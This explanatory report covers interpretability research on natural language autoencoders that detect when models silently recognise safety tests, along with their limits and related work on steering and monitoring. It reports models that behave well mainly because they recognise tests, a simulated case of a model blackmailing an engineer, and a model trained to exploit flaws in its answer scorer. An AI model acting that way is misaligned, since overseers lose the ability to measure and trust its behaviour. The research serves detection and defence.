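Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for cases where a model recognises a safety test without stating this in its output. This matters because a model that behaves well only during tests could be unsafe in ordinary use. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of recognition in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% on a public coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations.

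Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers tried to make recognition more or less likely. They rewrote the tests to look more realistic and pushed the model's activations towards or away from the pattern associated with testing. The NLA measurements generally moved in the expected direction.

The percentages are less meaningful on their own, and the researchers recommend using them only to compare tests or conditions. They examined 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any one description referred to a test. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by chance. The method can also miss what the model openly writes. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the written reasoning did, because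 the 50 tokens usually didn't include the relevant passage.

Examining more tokens would take a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. After the initial training on summaries, training one NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took another day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This fits the published tests, in which the tools' descriptions are useful for suggesting what to investigate but often wrong in detail.

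### Safety improvements so far

Lee and colleagues' survey links nearly 70 papers on interpretation to ways of making language models safer, such as steering their activations, editing their parameters and checking their outputs. Most of these techniques act on a model's internals. The survey lists using training-data attribution for safety as an open problem.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the study of model internals and ask whether it makes models safer. They discuss editing, steering and monitoring as applications, but say it is unclear whether current methods are suited to the important failures that other methods miss. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

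The clearest success for text explanations was in helping researchers diagnose why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. A developer can remove these examples, but the paper does not report testing the model before and after doing so.

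Steering, which changes a model's activations directly without translating them into text, has improved a safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This gave the developers a more realistic measurement but did not make the model safer.

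Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed flaws in the software that scored its answers, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, automated investigators identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one. The result also depended on which layer of the network the NLA described. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. The tool helped investigators connect the habits to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.
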